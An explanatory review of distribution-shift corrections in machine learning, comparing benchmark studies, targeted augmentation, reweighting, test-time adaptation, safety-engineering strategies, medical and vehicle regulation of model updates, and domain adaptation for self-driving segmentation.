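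Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Wiles and colleagues present their results as evidence of progress over standard training. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Wiles and colleagues counted pretraining and augmentation as methods to test, while DomainBed gave both to every method, including standard training, on five of its seven datasets. Wiles and colleagues' averages also give datasets of simple objects twice the weight of real applications, which favours pretraining. The studies agree about domain generalisation algorithms, which Wiles and colleagues found were rarely much better than hand-designed augmentation.

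### Separating new features from misleading ones

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) argue in *OoD-Bench* that results on DomainBed are close because benchmarks contain two kinds of mismatch and most methods can handle at most one. In diversity shift, some features appear in only one of the training and test distributions, such as snow that is absent from training. In correlation shift, a feature appears in both, but its relation to the label changes, as with a spurious correlation. Both definitions cover only features that do not determine the label. They also assume that label frequencies and the labelling rule stay the same, so they exclude label shift and concept shift.

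For a feature z that takes separate values, the two measures are

diversity shift = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, summed over values found in only one distribution;

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(P(z)Q(z)) × Σ |P(y|z) − Q(y|z)|, summed over values found in both, with the inner sum over labels y.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose that in both training and deployment, half of a set of bear and dog photographs have snow in the background and half have grass. In training, 90% of the snow pictures and 10% of the grass pictures show bears. In deployment, half of the pictures with each background show bears. For each background, the square root is 0.5 and the inner sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so their product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The correlation shift is half the total for the two backgrounds, ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the diversity shift is zero. If all the deployment pictures showed a beach instead, the diversity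 shift would be 1.

For real images, the researchers train a network to distinguish training examples from deployment examples and estimate both measures from its internal features. The network receives the label as well as the image, so this procedure requires labelled deployment data.

Ye and colleagues compared standard training with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift, including Camelyon17, and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where it beat standard training by more than the error bar and lost a point for each where it did worse by more than the error bar. No method came out ahead under both kinds of shift. Three were ahead under diversity shift but behind under correlation shift, and two others were ahead under correlation shift but behind under diversity shift.

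This evidence for two separate rankings is weak, because the score ignores the size of each difference. One method, MMD, earned +2 under diversity shift because it gained half a point or less on three datasets and lost 4.3 points on the fourth. Its average accuracy was 69.7%, below standard training's 70.5%. Under correlation shift, both winners earned their only point on Coloured MNIST. IRM doubled the accuracy there, from 29.9% to 60.2%, but it was no better than standard training on photographs of faces or of animals and vehicles. Ye and colleagues also chose the settings for Coloured MNIST using data from the test environment, an advantage that IRM had also needed in DomainBed. They acknowledge that current methods remain largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

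### Why changing the colours both hurt and helped

Results on Camelyon17 appear to contradict each other. Wiles and colleagues report that colour jitter, which randomly alters an image's colours, harmed performance on these slides, though it was essential on two of the simple-object datasets. But in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) raised accuracy at an unseen hospital from 65.2% to 90.5% by altering the colours. RandAugment, a collection of general image changes, reached only 75.3%.

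Laboratories dye tissue with haematoxylin and eosin to make its structure visible, and the resulting colours vary between hospitals. In the three training hospitals, tumour patches and normal patches also differ in average colour, so a network can use colour as a shortcut that then fails elsewhere. Gao and colleagues used a method called stain colour jitter to remove this shortcut. It works in three steps:

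1. Take the negative logarithm of each pixel's red, green and blue values. Dye absorbs light exponentially, so this gives numbers proportional to the amount of dye. Multiplying them by the inverse of a known matrix M, which describes how each dye absorbs each colour, gives S, the amount of each dye at that pixel.
2. Replace S with αS + β, where α is a random number close to 1 and β a random number close to 0.
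3. Convert the result back into a picture with exp(−(αS + β)M).

The new image looks like the same tissue stained slightly more or less heavily. According to *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023), the change randomises the average stain level but keeps all other information that could help the prediction.

General colour jitter doesn't account for the dyes, so it can produce colours that no laboratory would and can weaken the contrast between cell nuclei and their surroundings. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a model may waste capacity on augmentations that don't match the real variation. The two findings are therefore compatible, and both studies recommend imitating the variation expected where the model will be used.

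The conflicting results probably have other causes besides the difference in dyes. The studies used different networks, and Wiles and colleagues plotted the effect of each image change as a deviation from the mean, so a change that "harmed" performance in that plot could still have been better than no change. Neither study compared the two kinds of jitter directly.

Results on Camelyon17 also vary widely between training runs. Gao and colleagues ran each method 20 times, and the standard error of 2.6 points for uncorrected training implies a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs. A team that trained each model only once could easily misjudge which method is best. This variation may be one reason studies disagree about DANN. Wiles and colleagues found it among the best methods for unseen hospitals, while Gao and colleagues measured 64.5%, slightly below uncorrected training.

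### Which differences to remove

Gao and colleagues call stain jitter a targeted augmentation because it randomises only the differences between environments that are unrelated to the label. Other differences can be useful, such as how advanced the cancers are at each hospital. This affects how the cells look, and a model that ignored every difference between hospitals would lose that information.

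They analysed a simplified problem with linear models, where D is the number of training environments and p is the number of features that vary between environments. They measured excess error, which is the error above that of the best possible model. Without augmentation, when D is smaller than p, the excess error is on average at least (1 − D/p) times that of a model that ignores all p features. With three hospitals and 505 such features, the number in their simulations, that fraction is 99.4%. More slides from the same three hospitals would not help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data from each. Targeted augmentation removes the misleading features, and the excess error then shrinks roughly as log(D)/D once there are enough environments for the useful features that remain.

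They tested the same idea on animal photographs by cutting out each animal and pasting it onto another background. They measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights rare and common species equally. Pasting animals onto any background raised the score on cameras not used in training from 30.2 to 34.7. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species raised it to 36.5. The background shows the habitat, which helps to identify a blurred animal, so fully randomising it discards evidence.

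The result was similar for bird calls. Mixing each call with background sound from the same region raised the score on unseen microphones from 27.8 to 37.8, while using sound from any region raised it to only 33.7. In a separate check on part of the test data, Gao and colleagues trained a model on just 365 labelled clips from the new microphones. It scored 51.9, higher than the best correction that used no local labels. Same-region mixing closed roughly 40% of the gap between the original score and that model's.

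Targeted augmentation requires someone to know which differences are misleading, and Gao and colleagues designed their augmentations by hand for each task. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) extends the approach to the frequencies that make up an image.

### Corrections for tables

Augmentations that vary the staining in tissue images don't apply to tabular data, so it needs other corrections. Each column has a meaning, such as age or income, and a team can compare its distribution in training and deployment directly. This makes importance weighting more practical for tables than for images.

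*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weighting method for tabular data that avoids estimating the full ratio Q(X)/P(X). The method divides each column's values into ten bins and chooses weights so that each bin holds the same share of the weighted training data as of the deployment data. Many sets of weights can do this, so the method picks the one closest to equal weights, which limits the loss of precision.

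Matching only the mean of the inputs can miss differences that affect a model's answers. Suppose the training inputs are −1 and 1 in equal numbers and the deployment inputs are −2 and 2. Both have a mean of zero, but a model that changes its answer at 1.5 gives the same answer to both training inputs and different answers to the two deployment inputs. Amoukou and colleagues prove that if the matched quantities can express every disagreement between two models in the family, the distance term D in the domain adaptation bound disappears. The bins only approximate this condition. Matching columns one at a time can also miss a change in their combinations, such as young people becoming richer while older people become poorer. The method also matches the distribution of the model's predictions, which may catch some of these changes.

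The method's developers report that, in their own comparisons, it estimates a model's deployment error 30–70% better than earlier methods and also adapts models better. The bound still includes the λ term, however, and Amoukou and colleagues say that no reweighting method can be expected to work reliably when λ is large.

### Adapting the model during use

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested in 2020 that methods which adapt during use were promising. The two large comparisons that followed each tested one such method, with little success.

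Wiles and colleagues found that BN-Adapt did not consistently beat the baselines on their datasets. Many networks standardise their internal signals by subtracting each signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, using values measured in training. BN-Adapt measures the mean and standard deviation again on deployment inputs. This can cancel a uniform change, such as a new camera making every picture darker.

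The method can also go wrong when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a signal averages 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, and half the training patients are sick. After subtracting the mean of 0.5, the two groups average 0.5 and −0.5, and the model can separate them at zero. If only 5% of patients are sick in deployment, the new mean is 0.05. Healthy patients now average −0.05, so random variation pushes almost half of them above the threshold. The original model would have worked better because the scanner hasn't changed.

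Ye and colleagues tested adaptive risk minimisation, which trains a network in advance to adjust to batches of unlabelled inputs. It did worse than standard training on three of the four datasets dominated by diversity shift, including Camelyon17, where it scored 93.5% compared with 94.7%. Under correlation shift, it beat standard training by 4.7 points on the coloured digits but trailed it by 4.8 on photographs of animals and vehicles. Two methods are too few to judge the whole family, but neither was a safe default.

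### Does large-scale pretraining make the choice unnecessary?

A network trained on a vast range of images may have already seen conditions like the new ones it meets in use, so the choice of correction may hardly matter. Results on Camelyon17 seem to support this.

| Starting point | Accuracy without the added correction | Best added correction |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining (Gao and colleagues) | 65.2% | 90.5%, stain jitter |
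| Pretraining on ImageNet (Ye and colleagues) | 94.7% | 95.5%, entropy regularisation |
| Pretraining as CLIP (Gao and colleagues) | 96.0% | 97.1%, stain jitter |

CLIP is a large model trained on images and their captions. A network that started from CLIP, with no correction for stain, did better than one trained from scratch with stain jitter. Starting from CLIP also reduced the benefit of stain jitter from 25 points to one. Wiles and colleagues likewise note that the largest gains on the WILDS benchmark came from larger models and better augmentation.

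But the rows of the table differ in more than pretraining. The networks have different designs, and Ye and colleagues also used general augmentation and tuned each method separately. Wiles and colleagues tested pretraining as a method in its own right on Camelyon17 and did not find it among the best. The table therefore shows that a pretrained model can do very well on these slides, but not how much pretraining contributes.

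Even with CLIP, the choice of correction mattered. Stain jitter reduced the error rate from 4.0% to 2.9%, removing more than a quarter of the remaining errors. For a system that screens many patients, this could matter more than a larger gain on a model too inaccurate to use.

Pretraining also left much of the gap between familiar and new cameras on iWildCam. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 46.5 on familiar cameras and 30.2 on new ones, a gap of 16 points. CLIP scored 55.6 and 43.5, a gap of 12. Pasting animals onto suitable backgrounds then added two points on the new cameras. CLIP dates from 2021, and larger models may narrow the gap further, but Gao and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that it will close.

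Benchmarks can also overstate how much pretraining will help in a specialised application. Ye and colleagues did not use ImageNet pretraining on one of their datasets because its animals and vehicles largely overlapped with the ImageNet classes. A pretrained model would partly be recognising kinds of objects it had already seen. A team working with an unusual sensor has no such advantage unless the pretraining data includes similar readings. Models pretrained on pathology slides or patient records are meant to provide this advantage in medicine. For tabular data in general, Amoukou and colleagues still described tree-based models as the state of the art in 2026 and used them in their experiments. These models are normally trained only on the task's own data.

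Pretraining can also give a network good features without determining which ones it uses. Wiles and colleagues created a spurious correlation in Camelyon17 by making almost all the training patches from any one hospital either tumour or normal, and pretraining did not help. A network that recognises both cell shapes and staining styles can still learn to diagnose from the staining, which varies by hospital, because both features predict the training labels. Pretraining provides no information about how common a disease will be at a new clinic, so the model's probabilities may still need correcting for label shift.

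## What else about an application decides which corrections can be used?

Two applications can have the same statistical mismatch and still need different corrections. In the clinic described earlier, the share of sick patients rose from 5% to 15%, and the right correction was to multiply everyone's odds of being sick by about 3.35. Suppose a carmaker trains a pedestrian detector on video in which 5% of frames show a pedestrian, and a driver takes the car into a city centre where 15% of frames do. If pedestrians look the same in both places, this is also label shift, and the same factor applies.

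The clinic can use that factor. It needs about 1,000 patients, or a month's worth at 50 per working day, to estimate the flagged share to within three percentage points, and next month's patients will probably resemble this month's. The car's camera records 1,000 frames in under two minutes, but most of them show the same few people and streets, so they count as far fewer independent cases. By the time the software has seen enough different streets to estimate how common pedestrians are, the car may be on a motorway. An engineer would do better to choose one cautious threshold for both places or to set the threshold from a map. The two cases differ in how fast the deployment distribution changes compared with how fast anyone can measure it.

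### When nobody can know the deployment distribution

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, define safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities of outcomes are known, and it is the only one of the two that standard training deals with. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities. More information could reduce it in principle, but may be impractical to gather.

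A team may be unable to find out which input distribution its system will encounter in deployment. It then can't use importance weighting or domain adaptation, because both need at least a sample of deployment inputs. Even a training set from the right distribution can leave large regions of the input space empty. In those regions, the model's output depends on the type of model the team chose rather than on evidence.

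Their alternative is to borrow four strategies from general safety engineering.

| Strategy | Traditional example | Machine learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design (remove the hazard) | An airship without hydrogen | A model that people can read, or one that uses only causes of the outcome |
| Safety reserves (leave a margin) | A beam stronger than its expected load | A model chosen for its worst result over a range of possible deployment distributions |
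| Safe fail (stay safe when the main function fails) | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and passes the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Open data, public audits, and software that warns users about mistakes in setting it up |

A project at IBM shows how inherently safe design can work without any deployment data. The company wanted to predict which employees would resign in the next six months. The team insisted on a model made of readable rules, so it noticed that some rules relied on contracts that obliged staff from an acquired company to stay for a fixed time, a pattern that would disappear when the contracts ran out. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that explaining a complex model afterwards would not give the same assurance, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses. Inherently safe design suits tables much better than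 images, because columns have meanings and pixels don't. When the two researchers wrote, they knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design.

Safety reserves need only a range of possible conditions. Write θ for the unknown condition, R(h, θ) for the expected loss of model h under that condition, and R*(θ) for the lowest loss anyone could achieve by knowing θ in advance. The team then chooses the h that minimises

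max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)].

Suppose the share of driving in fog could be anything up to 50%. Model A errs on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, while model B errs on 2% and 5%. On training data with 1% fog, A has an error of about 1.2% and B about 2.0%, so standard training favours A. If half the driving is in fog, A errs on 10.5% of images and B on 3.5%. A can therefore be seven percentage points worse than B, while B is never more than one point worse than A, although it makes twice as many errors on clear images. The National Academies warn that a single model built to withstand every condition may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggest combining robustness with switching between models during use.

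### Getting data before release

A hospital considering a diagnostic model usually has an archive of its own scans. The vendor can use them to test, reweight or recalibrate the model before any doctor relies on it. A carmaker can't record its customers' journeys in advance, but it knows roughly what will vary, such as weather, light and road markings. It can therefore still use augmentation, train on several known environments or limit where the system may drive. The car's own errors can also take it into situations missing from the training data.

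Surgical robots pose a similar difficulty. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the robots' training data often shows well-trained surgeons performing elementary stitching, which may not represent the variety of a real operation. By contrast, a company that places web advertisements can train on billions of examples and try a new model on some of its customers first. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not regard errors in ad placement as a safety matter, and they observe that applications with more serious errors also tend to have more uncertainty. Corrections that depend on knowing the deployment distribution are therefore easiest to use in applications where errors are least serious.

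Access can improve after release, when cars start sending back recordings from the road. The National Academies say that systems in open worlds, where new kinds of object keep appearing, need a permanent process for detecting them, collecting examples and retraining. Before release, the manufacturer must assume, without being able to check, that the unfamiliar objects it used to test its novelty detector are typical of those the car will meet.

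### Waiting for the truth

A car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check its prediction within seconds. The National Academies give this as an example of a system that can recalibrate itself during use. If events it gives a 90% probability happen only 80% of the time, a few hundred independent predictions are enough to reveal the error. But the car gets this feedback only for pedestrians it has detected, so recalibrating the predicted paths does not correct the detector.

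Many diagnoses take months to confirm. A doctor may need a second scan six months later to judge whether a spot on a lung is growing. If a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month and each outcome takes six months to confirm, the clinic will see about 6,000 more patients before the first month's results are complete.

Using the labels too early can also introduce an error. In the resignation project, the training data counted everyone still employed as a negative example, although some of them were about to leave. Medical records can likewise count patients as healthy because they haven't been diagnosed yet. Suppose 10% of patients will have a diagnosis within a year, and half of those diagnoses come in the first six months. The recorded rate at six months is then 5%, and a team that recalibrated its one-year predictions to match would roughly halve predicted risks that had been correct.

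The clinic can wait, use statistical methods for incomplete follow-up, or choose a correction that needs no new labels, such as the odds correction for label shift. The last option avoids the delay but again assumes that sick patients look the same as before.

### Time for a person to step in

When a model makes no prediction for a case, a person usually has to take it over. Low confidence does not identify every unfamiliar input, so Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of features. In the resignation data, one such case was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled no other employee.

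Human review only works if the decision can wait. A radiologist can look at a refused scan later the same day, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres if its driver takes five seconds to look up and work out what is wrong. For decisions made in milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh see only one option, a mechanism that brings the system to a reasonable stop, like the dead man's switch on a train.

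The number of decisions a model makes matters too. If a model refuses 2% of its cases, a department that reads 200 scans a day has four to review by hand. At the same rate, a vision system that processes ten frames a second would refuse 720 frames an hour, more than a driver could attend to.

A car can sometimes gain time by driving more cautiously. At 30 metres per second, it reaches an unidentified object 100 metres ahead in just over three seconds, but at 10 metres per second it has ten seconds to respond. The National Academies recommend that the car slow down and move closer until the camera can recognise the object, brighten its headlights at night, and keep well away from anything unfamiliar that might move. These measures reduce the harm from mismatch without changing the model, but they require a system that controls its own speed. A program that only reads X-rays can't take them,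 though it can request another image.

### How many different inputs there are

A collision-avoidance program for aircraft can work from a few numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations, which a computer could check in under three hours at a million per second. A small greyscale image, 100 pixels square with 256 shades, has about 10^24,000 possible versions. A self-driving car combines much larger colour images with laser measurements, so no team could collect data for every combination.

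This affects the choice of correction because a model that is accurate on every input does not need to know how common each one is. With L(x) again standing for the average loss on inputs of kind x,

Σ Q(x) L(x) ≤ max L(x)

for any deployment distribution Q. If the largest loss is acceptable, no covariate shift can make the average unacceptable, and weighting has nothing to correct. A change in P(Y|X) could still do harm, since it would change L(x) itself.

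A grid leaves gaps between the points it checks, and Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes a way to test them. For two neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂, engineers would calculate how far the model's output f can stray from a straight line between its outputs at those points:

max over α of |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|, with α between 0 and 1.

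A small result means the model does nothing unexpected in between. Dietterich cautions that existing methods for computing this result may not work for large problems. Images pose a further difficulty because the midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure, which a car's camera would not normally record.

Formal verification, which proves that a network behaves correctly for a whole range of inputs, has the same limits. The National Academies report that the leading methods handle networks trained on small benchmark datasets, which are orders of magnitude smaller than the models used for perception. Most of the proofs also concern slight changes to pixels, and the effects of weather on an image are hard to describe that way. Camera systems therefore have to be checked mostly by testing.

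### How much testing a severe error demands

A fatal error calls for a far lower failure rate than a minor one, and low rates are hard to prove. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk for a heavy truck on a freeway, a figure from a reliability textbook. Suppose a truck has run for n hours with no fatal failure. If its true rate is r per hour, and failures are independent, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−rn). That probability falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below about

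3/n.

Showing that the death rate is below 1 per 100 million hours of driving takes about 300 million hours without a death, or 34,000 years of continuous driving. A thousand trucks that each drove ten hours a day would need 82 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 474 million hours.

Varshney and Alemzadeh mention a crash that caused the first known death in over 130 million miles of driving with one automated system. At an average of 50 miles per hour, that is 2.6 million hours. Just before the crash, the record without a death could show only that the rate was below about 1.2 deaths per million hours, a bound more than 100 times Dietterich's limit.

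The calculation assumes that the test hours resemble deployment and that the model stays the same throughout. Strictly, any correction that retrains the model restarts the count, because the earlier hours tested a different model. Test-time adaptation is even harder to assess this way, since the model may change with every batch of inputs. Where errors are severe, corrections that don't change the tested model are therefore better suited, such as a narrower operational design domain or an independent braking system.

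A few points of benchmark accuracy are little evidence that a system can stay within one death per 100 million hours. A detector that judges ten frames a second with 97% accuracy makes 1,080 errors an hour, so no more than one in about 108 billion of its errors may be fatal. Raising the accuracy to 98% changes that limit only to one in 72 billion. A benchmark average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Dietterich contrasting machine learning's interest in average accuracy with safety engineers' concern for the worst case in high-risk areas.

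For a screening tool whose output a doctor reviews, the same gain can be worth having. One extra percentage point of accuracy means 100 more correct results among 10,000 patients, and a large labelled test set can measure it.

Because deaths are rare, counting near misses can shorten the time needed to check that a system is safe enough. If near misses were 1,000 times as common as deaths, a fleet would need about 300,000 hours to check that it meets a limit on deaths. But this works only if the ratio is known and the correction doesn't change it. Dietterich adds that the sensors fail to detect some near misses. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car may record that it kept the required two metres, even though it would have come closer if the pedestrian had stood still.

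### Changing a model after release

The law may prevent a manufacturer from applying a correction that works. As of late 2026, the rules differ between medicine, road vehicles and aviation.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers can get permission for changes in advance. Under a provision Congress added to Title 21 of the U.S. Code (*Food and Drugs*) in December 2022, a change that would normally need a new application can go ahead without one if it follows a predetermined change control plan approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The device must also be safe and effective without the change, so a manufacturer can't sell a model that doesn't work yet and promise to correct it at each hospital.

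The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 version explicitly included models updated automatically by software. In principle, this could allow test-time adaptation, but the tests of each change need acceptance criteria set in advance. It would be hard to show that a method that adapts using only unlabelled inputs had met an accuracy target.

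The makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring, retrained it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, no patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the team compared the two versions' results in subgroups. In the latest count, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices after release is still a draft from January 2025, although Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority.

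Road vehicles in many countries fall under UN Regulation 156. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that the regulation covers software updates and the systems manufacturers use to manage them. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approval or requires an extension. A carmaker can thus release a retrained model without having described the change years earlier. An over-the-air update must also take place while the vehicle is in a safe state, and a failed one must not leave the vehicle inoperable. The United States is not party to the agreement behind this regulation, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

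Further UN rules, for fully automated driving, should take effect in January 2027. They will require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and vehicles to record safety data, The Korea Herald reports in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. This should make mismatch easier to find after release.

Aviation is the most restrictive of the three. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that have stopped learning before approval. A manufacturer can replace such a model with a retrained one, but must treat the replacement as a design change and supply evidence for it, including evidence about the training data. This approach allows recalibration on the ground but does not cover models that adapt in flight.

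### Does the sector matter, or only its properties?

Much of the evidence supports the view that a team choosing a correction needs to know only how much data it has, how long labels take to obtain and how quickly it must act, regardless of whether the application is in medicine or driving. Varshney and Alemzadeh group surgical robots with self-driving cars, because both act on the physical world in real time, and group decisions about medical treatment with decisions about loans and parole. A hospital can therefore need one kind of correction for its surgical robot and another for its diagnostic software. A carmaker that uses a model to label road signs on a map has as much time for human review as a radiologist.

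Their grouping is too broad for some choices. When a surgical robot gets into difficulty, the team can restart it, continue by hand or postpone the operation. A car in fast traffic can do none of these safely in the second before a collision. An application's individual properties are a better guide to which corrections are feasible than its sector or broader class.

Regulators have begun to consider similar factors. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA proposes judging medical devices that use generative AI by their clinical significance and degree of autonomy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper does not set policy.

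An application's sector determines which law applies and how much risk the public accepts. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that society tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aviation. An image classifier in a car could therefore be allowed an update that one in an aircraft could not, even if both had the same data, delays and error rates.

The law can also change while the technical properties stay the same. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new version no longer discusses how urgent the clinician's decision is. A doctor in an emergency still has just as little time to check the software's advice, but the software may no longer count as a medical device.

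## What has worked in driving?

A self-driving car can run several learned programs at once. One might label the contents of camera images, another might find vehicles in laser measurements, and a third might set the steering and speed. Moving the car from a simulator to the street, or from Germany to the United States, affects each program differently, so a correction that helps one can be useless for another.

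### How a camera network learns from its own labels

Much of the research on cameras concerns semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, pedestrian or sky. Labelling one image by hand can take more than an hour. Images from a video game take much less time to label, because the software that draws the scene can be used to identify what each pixel shows.

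In a standard test, models train on GTA5, a collection of 24,966 labelled images from a video game. The deployment distribution is Cityscapes, which contains real street scenes in clear weather. Domain adaptation methods may train on 2,975 Cityscapes images but not on their labels, and researchers test the result on 500 others. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each of 19 classes, researchers divide the number of pixels that both the model and the true labels assign to that class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. They then average the results and report a percentage, which gives every class equal weight, including trains and roads.

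A popular way to adapt is self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe its simplest form:

1. Train a model on the labelled game images.
2. Use it to label the real images, giving each pixel the class it rates most likely. Researchers call these guesses pseudo-labels.
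3. Train a new model on the game images with their true labels and the real images with their pseudo-labels.

The new model also learns the old one's mistakes. In one test, this procedure raised the Cityscapes score only from 71.8 to 73.6, while a model trained on the real labels scored 85.0.

Newer methods keep improving the pseudo-labels during training. The version that Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *MIC*, developed uses two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", and repeats these steps 40,000 times:

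1. Train the student on labelled game images.
2. Use the teacher to label complete real images.
3. Hide about 70% of each real image, in square patches, and train the student to predict the teacher's labels for the whole image.
4. Weight the student's loss on each real image by the share of its pixels for which the teacher's confidence is above 96.8%.
5. Move the teacher's parameters φ slightly towards the student's parameters θ: φ ← 0.999φ + 0.001θ.

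Hiding patches of the image makes the student use the surroundings. The middle of a pavement can look just like road, but a visible kerb shows which it is. Confidence weighting reduces the influence of poor labels, which are most common early in training. The last step makes the teacher a running average of recent versions of the student, so one bad update to the student hardly changes the teacher's labels.

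All of this assumes that the teacher's confident labels are mostly right. If it confidently labels every train as a bus, the student will learn to do the same. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) lists scores of 89.9 on roads and 0.0 on trains for DACS, an early self-training method, and 80.4 on trains for MIC.

Self-training has also done better in driving than matching the features of the two distributions. Hoyer and colleagues compared earlier methods using the same network design. The adversarial method scored 44.2, while three self-training methods scored between 53.9 and 63.0.

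### From a video game to real streets

MIC reached 75.9 on Cityscapes in 2022. More recent methods often start from a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on a vast collection of images. With such models, *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached 78.2, and Englert and colleagues reached 79.8 using a method that Englert and Dubbelman (2025) designed for these models in *VFM-UDA++*.

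In 2026 Cheon and colleagues reached 77.4 with a conventional network pretrained on ImageNet, using foundation models only to help train it. One, the Segment Anything Model, outlines objects without naming them. If the teacher gives the same class to every pixel it labels with high confidence inside an outline, the method assigns that class to the whole object, so the student can also learn from the object's uncertain pixels. A second foundation model, DINOv3, provides a fixed reference point for each class, and training pulls the student's features towards it. With neither addition, the same network scored 75.2.

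These scores come from different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of adaptation. Englert and colleagues isolated it by testing the same network with and without adaptation. Adaptation raised the score from 71.8 to 79.8, closing 61% of a 13.2-point gap. They then repeated the experiment with other labelled training data, using both synthetic images (SYNTHIA, SynScapes and UrbanSyn) and real ones (BDD, Vistas and ACDC).

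| Labelled training data | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 61% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 54% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 34% |
| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | 36% |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −15% |

Adding SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn to the training data helped almost exactly as much as adapting the model trained on GTA5 alone. With three varied collections of real images, adaptation no longer helped. The −15% in that row means little, because the whole gap was only two points.

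Adaptation also made the result depend less on the choice of training data. Across the five rows, scores span 11 points without adaptation and three with it. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the unadapted model's score by 3.8 points and the adapted model's by 0.7. A team with no real labels can't easily tell which simulator is better, so adaptation protects it against a bad choice.

Englert and colleagues checked whether adapting a model to Cityscapes made it worse on other data. They tested on WildDash2, a varied collection of difficult scenes that they had not used for adaptation, and the score rose in all five cases. Adding more unlabelled Cityscapes images when adapting the GTA5 model made little difference to its score, which went from 79.8 to 79.5.

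Fine-tuning on a few local labels improved the model more than adapting it without labels. Englert and colleagues took the model trained on GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn and fine-tuned it on 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the training set. Its score rose from 79.7 to 83.0, compared with 81.5 for adaptation without labels. Combining fine-tuning on the 186 images with adaptation gave 85.1, the same as fine-tuning on all 2,975 labelled images. At an hour per image, one person could label 186 images in under five weeks.

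Englert and colleagues doubt that adaptation is essential for mainstream self-driving cars. They argue that companies can afford some labels for almost any place they want to drive, and probably own more varied data than academics. They still recommend adaptation as a fallback where the mismatch is large and labels are unavailable. Their experiments support the claim about varied data, but covered one main adaptation method and one deployment dataset. The researchers also assume that companies own more varied data.

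### From clear weather to fog, snow and night

ACDC contains street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. In the usual test, a model trains on labelled Cityscapes images and adapts to 1,600 unlabelled ACDC images. MIC scored 70.4, while Wei and colleagues' adapted models, built on two sizes of the foundation model DINOv2, scored 77.7 and 78.4.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the foundation model. Wei and colleagues also tested a model trained on Cityscapes but not on any ACDC images, and it scored 77.6. Adaptation therefore appears to have added less than a point, although the networks may have differed in size. Calculating the share of the gap closed would also require a score from a comparable model trained on labelled ACDC images.

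A team can lose some of the benefit of a foundation model by retraining too much of it. Wei and colleagues trained all 304 million of DINOv2's parameters on Cityscapes, and the model scored 68.9 on a separate set of ACDC images. It scored 71.5 when they froze the network and trained only the part that turns its features into labels. Their own method also keeps the network frozen but inserts about three million trainable parameters that adjust the features between its layers, and it scored 71.9. They suggest that training the whole network on a small dataset causes it to overfit and to lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

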